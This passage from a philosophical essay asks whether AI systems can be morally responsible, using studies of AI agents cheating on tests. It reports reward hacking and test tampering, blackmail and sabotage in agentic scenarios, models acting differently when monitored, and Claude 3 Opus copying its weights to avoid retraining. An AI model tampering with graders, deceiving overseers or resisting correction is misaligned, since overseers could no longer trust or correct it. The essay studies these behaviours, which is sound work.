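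The six other runs are poor evidence that o3 could act on the scientists' interests. All 20 runs used the same prompt, so random token sampling may explain the difference. The results with direct instructions are more informative, because the instructions gave o3 an explicit reason not to cheat and its rate of cheating hardly changed. However, METR acknowledges that the scientific scenario was rather contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

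Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran a larger experiment with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs when given no instruction about cheating, and in 8.5 per cent under his strictest instruction, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Most of the cheating therefore depended on what the prompt gave the models reason to do, which is much better evidence of reactivity than a single success. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the instruction.

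It is harder to say which reason moved the others. The list of forbidden methods may have helped them recognise what counted as cheating, so part of the improvement may have been in receptivity. The threat of failure gave them a new reason, like the camera that stops the thief. On either explanation, they need not have reacted to the original reason, which was that the tester wanted to know whether they could solve the problem.

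Other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, in which agents working on a task could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which is harder to explain as a mistake about the rules. On new problems with no submissions to copy, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen any submissions.

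The agents who copied a rejected cheat had in effect been told that it was unacceptable. Their reason not to cheat was at least as clear as before, but they were more likely to cheat. They resemble the late seminary students in this way. A model's record will depend heavily on how many of the scenarios we count include a bad example.

Cheating rates also vary widely between models, and the best current ones cheat rarely. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

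The tracker measures what AI systems do, but not whether they recognise the reasons against doing it. In one of the cases Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Its reactivity was at fault if it had noticed that the team needed the file. Otherwise, the problem was in its receptivity, or it failed to look. The score is the same in each case. A low score is just as ambiguous, because a model can avoid cheating out of regard for the user or because its training penalised anything that looked like cheating.

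### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested whether six models act on the values they state. The models stated their values in a range of cultural and social settings, then chose between actions that reflected those values and actions that went against them. Their choices often did not match their stated values, and the size of the gap depended on the value, the culture and the topic.

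This doesn't yet show that a model recognised a sufficient reason and failed to act on it. A man may sincerely value honesty and still pretend to like his dying aunt's poems, because he thinks kindness matters more. If a model endorses a value in general, we learn little about how much weight it gives that value in a particular case. We would need to know that the model judged the value decisive in the situation where it acted against it.

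*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer, because its tests also require the model to reason. Across 4,941 scenarios, models stated values, reasoned about what to do, and then wrote dialogue for the situation. The dialogue regularly departed from the stated values, even after explicit reasoning. The researchers also used other models as auditors, and found that correcting the reasoning before the model wrote the dialogue helped less reliably than rewriting the finished dialogue.

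If the models had only reasoned badly, correcting their reasoning should have worked better than rewriting. It worked less well, which suggests that some of the failure lay between judgment and conduct, where we would expect a failure of reactivity. But the reasoning may never have guided the dialogue at all. In that case it was not really the model's deliberation, and a fault in it or a correction to it would tell us little about the model's ability to recognise reasons or to act on them. The success of rewriting does not show that the original model could act on its values, since another model did the rewriting.

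### Harmfulness and refusal inside the network

Because statements and choices are both outputs, evidence of recognition that does not depend on what a model writes would be useful. Some researchers look for it in the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They take the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. This difference is a "direction" that they can use to detect harmfulness or add to the activations to see what changes.

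*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in a model's activations. At the last token of a request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place.

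Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tells them apart by asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. The model would normally reply "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. The second result is weaker evidence because, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of the paper, "No" was counted as a refusal in this test. A direction that promotes refusal might therefore produce that answer whether or not the model represents the request as harmful.

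A later study, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), supports the separation between recognising harm and refusing in a multilingual model. It found information about harm mainly in the middle layers of the network, in a form shared across languages. The change that accompanied refusal grew much larger in the later layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, with an overlap that never exceeded 0.10 on a scale where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction. A model can therefore detect harm in different languages and still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

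This only roughly resembles having receptivity in one place and reactivity in another. In Semler's terms, the harmfulness direction is evidence that a model can identify a morally relevant feature, but not that it treats the feature as a reason against helping.

We also can't infer from the separation which training stage produced each direction. The first study used models that had already been post-trained, so the representation of harmfulness might have come from pretraining, post-training or both.

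If adding a refusal signal can make a model turn down a harmless request, a refusal does not prove that the model was responding to harm. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog or which garden plants might poison your own dog. It may be reacting to the word "poison". We would have better evidence that it reacts to the moral reason if it refused the first request in any wording and answered the second. Even then, it might have learned only that developers reward refusals when somebody could get hurt.

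### Teaching a model the reasons for a rule

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant could have gained something by unethical means and did not. The rate at which the model blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. If the model had recognised reasons well and merely failed to act on them, examples of good behaviour alone should have helped more.

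Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, produced a similar result. None of these conversations showed an AI agent resisting temptation, yet a model that had learned to reason about somebody else's choice behaved better when it had to make its own. This is some evidence that the ability to recognise reasons is connected to the ability to act on them, though the assistant's careful advice was also an example of good conduct.

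The models' explanations suggest that recognition was part of the original problem. Before the extra training, one model noted that using an employee's affair against him could count as blackmail, but called this an "ethical gray area" and decided that its goal was more important. After the training on advice, a model in a similar scenario called blackmail manipulative and wrote that the goal did not justify it. The first model recognised a reason against blackmail, but perhaps not that the reason was *sufficient*. If its explanation was accurate, its failure was at least partly one of receptivity.

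The same behaviour can also teach different values, depending on the reasons a model has learned for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained them by the view that good things should be affordable, and the other's by a preference for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on identical examples of the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second tended to endorse pro-American political opinions.

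Someone who asked the two models only about cheese could not tell them apart. Like Frank and Insensitive Frank, they behave alike in the actual case and differently in others. Correct answers to a narrow set of questions don't show which reasons a model responds to, so we have to test it on cases its examples did not cover.

Li and colleagues also tested explanations in scenarios where a model working as a company's email agent could do harm to avoid being replaced. When they combined documents explaining the intended principles with examples of good answers in simple conversations, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. With examples that included written reasoning, but without the documents, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent. With far more of these examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well as it had with the documents. Since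 the examples also contain reasoning, this does not show that demonstrations of behaviour alone would be enough.

Finally, they compared three sets of documents based on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added detailed subrules, and the third explained the values behind the rules. They then measured how often the models reinterpreted their own rules to justify a harmful action.

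| Documents used in training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations worked best, but subrules also helped, so a model can sometimes apply a rule better without learning why the rule exists. The improvement looks more like one in receptivity than in reactivity, because a model that twists a rule to permit harm has either failed to see what the rule requires or is producing a rationalisation. Only if it is rationalising might it have recognised the reason it then ignored.

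None of this training targeted cheating on tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would prevent a model from learning to exploit a grader if training rewarded it. A model could therefore respond well to the reasons against blackmail and still ignore a plain instruction not to tamper with a score.

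## The verdicts each view gives for trained AI systems

Suppose a model would never blackmail anyone but tampers with its test scores whenever it can. Whether it is responsible for the tampering depends on the theory of responsibility, and some theories give clearer verdicts than others.

1. Evidence that we can actually obtain settles it.
2. It stays the same when we redescribe the system without changing any fact about how the system works.
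3. It tells us what further evidence would change it.

A clear verdict can still be wrong. A theory that counted a model as responsible whenever it had more than a trillion weights would give clear verdicts, but they would have nothing to do with responsibility.

With AI systems, testers could run many of the experiments that philosophers can only imagine running on people. They can copy a model, give it the same task a hundred times and alter one sentence each time, whereas nobody can put Daniel back on the balcony with his brother's violin and change only one of his beliefs.

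Fischer and Ravizza, McKenna, and Brink and Nelkin wrote their definitions for people. The verdicts below are inferences from those definitions, not these philosophers' claims about AI. Each verdict assumes, for the sake of argument, that the system is an agent, that its mechanism is its own, and that it meets any other conditions for responsibility, such as knowing that it is the one acting.

### Three invented systems

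Suppose testers put three AI systems that do office work and programming through the same 200 situations. In each situation, the system could do something wrong, such as reading a customer's private messages or tampering with a test, and has a sufficient moral reason to refrain. The testers have good evidence of whether the system recognised this reason and whether it refrained because of it.

System A recognises the reason in 190 situations but acts on it only once.

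System B recognises the reason in 171 of 180 ordinary situations and acts on it in all 171. In the other 20 situations, which are coding tasks graded by a program, it recognises the reason in 19 and acts on it in none.

System C recognises the reason in only 20 of the 180 situations in which it refrains, though its total may look like the best record of the three. In the other 160, something else stops it, perhaps a rule to refuse any request that contains the word "password".

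| System | Reasons recognised | Recognised reasons acted on | Share of recognised reasons acted on | Share of all situations in which it does both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 190 of 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| B, overall | 190 of 200 | 171 | 90% | 85.5% |
| B, ordinary situations | 171 of 180 | 171 | 100% | 95% |
| B, graded coding | 19 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 20 of 200 | At most 20 | At most 100% | At most 10% |

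C could have perfect reactivity by this measure because it recognises so few reasons. The last column avoids this problem, but it hides the difference between A, which fails to act on reasons, and C, which fails to recognise them. Brink and Nelkin see a similar drawback in their definition of moderate responsiveness, which combines recognising a reason with conforming to it, and they suggest we may need to assess the two separately.

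Responsibility is for particular actions, so we need one action from each system. Suppose A reads a customer's messages and B tampers with the test in a graded coding task, each recognising that what it does is wrong. Suppose C also reads a customer's messages, but without recognising any reason not to.

### What one success shows

On Fischer and Ravizza's original theory, A is responsible. It recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, and its single success makes its mechanism weakly reactive. They hold that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason, so they would infer that A could also have acted on the reason given by the customer's privacy.

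This verdict seems clear, because testers need to record only one success to reach it, and no further failures could overturn it. Even if A had failed in all 190 situations, there might have been a 191st in which it would have succeeded, and weak reactivity requires only one such possibility. The theory therefore gives testers a way to show that A is responsible but no realistic way to show that it isn't.

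Language models make this worse because they give every possible next token some probability. Unless developers exclude the least probable tokens, even a model that almost never leaves the messages alone will, in some possible run, write that it ought to and then do so. If such a run is enough, nearly every model that recognises reasons is weakly reactive.

Fischer and Ravizza can answer that the agent must refrain *for that reason*, and that a lucky series of tokens does not show this, just as a hole-in-one does not show that a poor golfer has the ability to hit one. This is a good answer, but A's actual success then needs the same scrutiny. Testers could repeat the situation in which A succeeded 100 times. If A refrains 95 times, its success was probably not luck, but if it refrains only twice, it probably was, and the case for holding A responsible for anything becomes very weak.

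B is responsible too, as long as it has only one mechanism. It acts on reasons in 171 ordinary situations, so on the original theory it is able to act on them in coding. Todd and Tognazzini object that Fischer and Ravizza's definitions test whether a mechanism works properly in the abstract, but not whether it is suitably connected to the agent's actual circumstances. Their objection is about recognising reasons, but B has the same problem with acting on them. Their extra requirement does not solve this problem, because B recognises the actual reason.

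The verdict on C depends on which 20 reasons it recognises. Fischer and Ravizza set no minimum number, but the pattern of reasons recognised must make sense. If C recognises reasons only when the request arrives on a Tuesday, its receptivity isn't regular and it is not responsible. If it recognises every risk of physical injury and nothing else, an interviewer could understand the pattern. C might then be responsible for reading the messages, even though it doesn't recognise privacy as a reason, just as Tony doesn't recognise your pain as one.

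With a language model, somebody could actually hold the interview that Fischer and Ravizza imagine. Todd and Tognazzini explain that an agent must be disposed to tell a story that makes sense of her pattern, but need not actually tell it. A fluent model may be disposed to tell a good story about almost any pattern, including one it does not have. The interviewer would need to test the model's explanation by giving the model new situations, as well as judge whether the explanation sounds sensible.

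### What a pattern of action adds

If we keep the mechanism-based view but require patterned reactivity, A is no longer responsible, because one success in 190 is not a pattern. A series of successes over an intelligible range of situations would change this verdict.

A higher score would not be enough. Suppose the developers update A and it now acts on 40 of the 190 reasons (21 per cent), but all 40 requests contain the word "please". Testers could reword the requests to see whether A's good behaviour depends on that word or on the reasons. If it depends on the word and not the reasons, A still has no suitable pattern. McKenna made the same point about Edwina and the Yankees cap.

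Failures are now evidence as well. If B could act on half of the reasons it recognises in graded coding, and the tasks are independent, it would fail 19 times in a row only about once in half a million attempts. The 19 failures are therefore strong evidence against that level of reactivity. They are weaker evidence against a low level, since a system that acted on 15 per cent of such reasons would fail 19 times in a row about one time in 20. Weak reactivity is hard to disprove because the failures cannot rule out a single possible success.

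These calculations assume that B behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Sekatskaya cites two findings that give reason to doubt this. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3 Opus behaved differently depending on whether it inferred that anyone was monitoring it, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that models could internally register a test scenario as fake before writing anything. If B refrains in ordinary situations only because it thinks someone is watching, it resembles the thief who responds to cameras, which would trouble Brink and Nelkin but not Fischer and Ravizza. Testers would need to include situations that B has no reason to think are tests.

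A mechanism-based view can also give verdicts in degrees. Coates and Swenson, who build on Fischer and Ravizza's account, argue that how responsible someone is can depend on how closely the scenarios in which her mechanism responds resemble the actual one. If A's only success came in a routine office task, it would have somewhat more control over reading the messages than if it had succeeded only when a life was at stake. Fischer's spheres of responsiveness suggest the same distinction.

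This helps with A but not much with B, because it is hard to say how similar B's successes are to its failures. A tester can remove the grader by deleting one sentence from the instructions, so a scenario without a grader looks very close to the actual one. But if that sentence makes B work in a completely different way, the scenario is much further from the actual one than the wording suggests.

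### Counting mechanisms by training stage

If B's developers first trained it on examples of considerate behaviour and later rewarded it for high scores on coding tasks, one might say that B has two mechanisms, a considerate one for ordinary situations and a score-seeking one for graded tasks.

This would change the result, because the tampering would then come from a mechanism that recognised 19 reasons and acted on none of them. B is not responsible if we require patterned reactivity. The original theory would probably give the same verdict, since B's 171 successes came from the other mechanism and no longer count. However, testers could not prove that the score-seeking mechanism would fail in every possible scenario.

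If we count B as having one mechanism, B is responsible on both theories. On the original theory, this is because B can act on some reasons, and a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. On the patterned version, it is because acting on 171 of 190 recognised reasons is an intelligible pattern, provided we allow a local exception, as Fischer and Ravizza allow some mistakes in recognition. Only the way we count mechanisms has changed, so both theories' verdicts depend on how we describe B.

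One could also divide a system by saying that pretraining produced its recognition of reasons and post-training produced its conduct. This makes no difference for A, because Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed but define responsiveness by whether *the agent* recognises the reason and acts on it. The recognition and the action can therefore come from different parts of the system or different stages of training.

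The number of training stages is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. A mechanism is the way an action comes about, and training is usually over by the time the system acts. A woman who learned to read at school and to drive from her uncle may use both skills in a single process when she obeys a road sign. In a language model, the stages usually adjust many of the same weights, so all of them may shape one process. A single stage could also give a model two very different mechanisms.

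Experiments on the network would be better evidence. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears in B only when B expects a score. When they suppress the pattern, B acts on 17 of the 19 reasons in graded coding, and its conduct elsewhere stays the same. The pattern is then a large part of the explanation for the tampering. But we could call it either a second mechanism or an obstacle within B's only mechanism. On the original theory, B is probably excused under the first description and responsible under the second. Fischer and Ravizza faced the same choice with Brown, and their theory provides no way to make it for B.

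### What agent-based views say

McKenna's test starts from the reason the system actually had. The 200 situations involve many different reasons, so the testers need a new set for each action. For A, they would keep the customer's privacy at stake and vary what else A believes, such as that the customer has been rude, that the work is urgent, or that no one will find out. If A reads the messages in nearly all of these situations, it was probably unable to act on the privacy reason, and McKenna's view implies that it is not responsible.

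B is a harder case. Suppose it was writing a payroll program, and the reason not to tamper with the test was that staff might be paid the wrong amount. The testers keep that reason and change B's other beliefs, one of which is that a program will grade its work. If they may change that belief, B will refrain from tampering in many of the scenarios and may well pass, but if they must keep it, B fails.

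Removing the grader removes whatever was stopping B from acting on the reason. McKenna forbids changes that make the reason much stronger, but this does not rule out removing the grader, since wrong payments are no worse without it. To get a clear verdict, he has to add that the test holds fixed whatever explains the failure, as it holds fixed David's presence in the room in Milena's case. With that addition, B is not responsible for tampering.

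Brink and Nelkin's basic definition counts all the situations together. B recognises and conforms to the reason in 171 of 200, which seems regular enough, so it is responsible. A does so in only one of 200 and is not. If we group situations with similar reasons and pressures, as they suggest, B's record in graded coding is zero out of 20, so it is not responsible there. They already accept excuses this narrow, such as kleptomania, a compulsion confined to one area of life, and B's failure could be similar.

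Brink and Nelkin's verdict on C depends on whether it lacks the capacity to recognise the reason or merely fails to use it. The testers counted what C recognised without help, but they could rerun the 180 other situations with an added sentence asking C to consider who might object. If C still recognises almost nothing, it probably lacks the capacity and is not responsible. If it now recognises the reason in 170, it is more like someone who makes a cruel joke because she didn't stop to think.

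That would not be conclusive, because the extra sentence might provide something C cannot produce on its own. A driver who sees a cyclist only when her passenger shouts may have been careless or may have poor eyesight. The testers could look for cases in which C generates the question without being prompted. If it does so whenever the user is important but not otherwise, it has the capacity and uses it selectively.

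The table gives each view's verdict on the actions chosen above. The verdicts for C are based on the assumptions that prompting does not help and that privacy is not among the 20 reasons C recognises.

| View | Is A responsible? | Is B responsible? | Is C responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fischer and Ravizza's original theory | Yes | Yes with one mechanism, probably not with two | Only if the 20 reasons form an understandable pattern |
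| Mechanism-based view with patterned reactivity | No | Yes with one mechanism, no with two | Only if the 20 reasons form an understandable pattern |
| McKenna | No | No, if the test keeps the grader | No |
| Brink and Nelkin, all situations together | No | Yes | No |
| Brink and Nelkin, with groups | No | No, if graded coding is its own group | No |

The views that require a pattern of action agree about A, wherever they locate responsiveness. The mechanism-based and agent-based views disagree about C, but only because neither mechanism-based view in the table requires receptivity to the actual reason. If we add that requirement, as Todd and Tognazzini propose, C is excused on every view. Only the verdict on B depends on how we divide up the system or its situations.

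### Whether agent-based views only move the difficulty

A defender of mechanisms could say that agent-based theorists have at least as much trouble with B. They avoid counting its mechanisms but still have to decide what the agent is and which situations belong together.

The choice of agent can change the verdict. Suppose a company sells the same network as an office assistant and as a coding tool, with different instructions, and a program grades everything the coding tool does. The network as a whole acts on 171 of the 190 reasons it recognises, but the coding tool acts on none of the 19 it recognises. On Brink and Nelkin's basic definition, the network is responsible for the tampering and the coding tool isn't, although the same computation produced it.

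However, the choice of agent matters much less if we first decide which situations count. If we consider only graded coding tasks, neither the network nor the coding tool acts on any of the 19 reasons it recognises. The number of mechanisms also stops mattering, provided we require a pattern of action, because a broad mechanism and a narrow one have the same record in those tasks. We still have to justify the choice of situations.

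Experiments can help identify the right group. B fails when it writes code and a program grades it, and so far these two conditions have always occurred together. Testers could separate them by adding 20 coding tasks with no grader and 20 essays graded by a program. If B acts on nearly all the reasons it recognises in the ungraded coding tasks and almost none in the graded essays, then grading rather than coding explains its failure, and the right group is graded work of any kind. Testers could then check whether it matters that the grader is a program rather than a person, or that B can see the grader's code.

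This process may never end, because someone can always suggest a narrower trigger, but testers can check the prediction that follows from each suggestion. If B fails whether or not it can see the grader's code, there is no reason to divide the group on that basis. Asking whether graded coding "really" involves a separate mechanism doesn't lead to a further test in the same way.

So agent-based views move the difficulty to a question that evidence can answer better. This advantage doesn't come from testing agents, because a mechanism theorist could get the same verdict on B by restricting her scenarios to those that contain whatever explains the failure. But she would have to give up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, since that claim implies that B's successes elsewhere are enough to show it could have acted well in graded coding.

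Every view still has the problem of how to describe the reason, as it did with Tony. If the reason not to tamper is that tampering would deceive the user, B acts on the same reason whenever it answers honestly in its office work. Experiments can show which features of a situation affect B's conduct, but not which description of the reason matters morally.

### Instructions and rewards as excuses

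Perhaps B was able to refrain but was under too much pressure for blame to be fair. On Brink and Nelkin's theory, a situational excuse requires an obstacle outside the agent, and what lies outside an AI agent depends on what we count as the agent. If the company tells B to make every test pass, whatever it takes, that instruction is outside the network but part of the deployed system. It could therefore be a situational pressure if the agent is the network, but a fact about the agent's capacities if the agent is the deployed system.

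On Brink and Nelkin's independent model, the difference matters because competence and freedom from pressure have separate minimums. If we treat the grader as an outside pressure, B meets both minimums and is responsible, since its general competence looks adequate and the prospect of a low score would not excuse an ordinary adult. On the interacting model, we ask whether this system had a fair opportunity to refrain under this pressure. B could then be excused, like the teenager who can resist temptation alone but not among friends. We also don't need to decide whether the instruction is inside or outside the agent, so the interacting model is less vulnerable to redescription.

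Instructions may also justify what B does or mislead it, rather than put pressure on it. If a security team asks B to attack its grader so the team can find flaws, tampering is not wrong. B then has a justification rather than an excuse, and the task does not belong among the 200 situations. If the instructions contain the false claim that nobody will use the payroll program, B may not know that anyone could be harmed. As with Rosie, an order puts little pressure on B if B has nothing to lose by disobeying.

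The phrase "reward pressure" can refer to two things. One is the reward B received during training, which is in the past by the time B writes the payroll program. That reward may have left B unable to act on certain reasons, much as years of drinking can leave someone with a craving she can't resist, but it is not a pressure in the situation. On Agule's argument about the abused murderer, this history excuses B only if it damaged B's capacities.

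The other is an expected consequence. B might tamper because it expects a low score to lead to retraining or replacement. Sekatskaya argues that current alignment methods already depend on coercion, since they require AI systems to comply under threat of modification or termination. As evidence that models track such threats, she cites an experimental setting in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of cases. It did so in only 0.5 per cent when it had no information about a new training objective.

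Sekatskaya uses these results to argue that control encourages deception, not that AI systems have an excuse. But if she is right about coercion, some of their wrongdoing could resemble that of the woman who drives the getaway car, even if no one meant to threaten them. Brink and Nelkin think that natural forces can excuse people too, and cite Aristotle's example of a captain who must throw valuable cargo overboard in a storm. An automatic retraining process could put a system in a similar position.

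We would first need to know whether the threat explains what B did. Testers could repeat the graded tasks while giving B good evidence that its scores will not affect its future. If B then acts on 17 of the 19 reasons, the expected consequence was probably the main obstacle, and B may have a situational excuse. If B still acts on none, it more likely lacks the capacity to act on them. It might also care more about scores than about the staff, which would not excuse it if it could have acted otherwise.

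Even if the threat explains the tampering, B is excused only if we could not fairly expect it to resist. The Model Penal Code's test refers to a person of reasonable firmness, and it also requires that the defendant was not responsible for being under duress. It is unclear what reasonable firmness would be for an AI system. If we compare B with models that had the same training, they may all give in, but we don't excuse a gang member because the rest of his gang would have done the same. If we compare it with the best current models, which rarely cheat, we may be holding B to a standard that its own training put out of reach. The excuse also depends on how bad retraining would be for B. Someone who thinks that changing its weights does not harm it will see very little basis for an excuse.

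The experiment can therefore show whether B's failure comes from the situation or from its capacities, but the verdict on duress also depends on a judgment about B's interests. On this point, Brink and Nelkin's theory is less clear than McKenna's, which focuses on the system's ability to recognise reasons and act on them. That clarity alone is not a good enough reason to prefer McKenna's view. If threats can make it unfair to blame someone who was able to refrain, a theory that omits them is clearer only because it leaves out something important.

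### Which component failed

The mechanism-based view has an advantage for someone who has to repair a system. That person needs to know more than whether the system is responsible, and examining the process that led to an action can show which part of the process went wrong.

An AI system might have three components. A writing model produces two versions of the payroll program, one honest and one that tampers with the test. A reviewing model marks the second version as dishonest. A selector submits the version with the higher score, which is the dishonest one. If we test the system as a single agent, we learn that it recognised a reason and did not act on it. If we follow the process that led to the submission, we learn that the selector does not use the reviewer's comments. We can confirm this by changing the comments while keeping the scores the same, which never changes the selector's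 choice.

The same result could occur if the selector always obeyed the reviewer but the reviewer failed to notice the tampering. The company would then need to replace the reviewer instead. This diagnosis would also help it predict other failures, since the reviewer is likely to miss similar tampering in any other product that uses it.

Mechanisms are also easier to count in systems like this than in people. Engineers built the components separately and can replace them one at a time, so they can tell where one ends and another begins without relying on intuition. The boundaries inside a single network like B's are much less obvious, and researchers would have to find them by experiment.

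An agent-based theorist can use the same diagnosis. If she says we should test B in situations that contain whatever explains its failure, she needs to find out what that is, which may require looking inside the system. She will add that we can find the faulty component without knowing whom to blame. The selector is no more blameworthy than a worn brake cable, and whether the whole system is responsible still depends on what it could do with the selector it had. If the system submits the honest version 18 times out of 19 after the company installs a new selector, we learn what the old system lacked, but we can't conclude that the old system could have acted differently.
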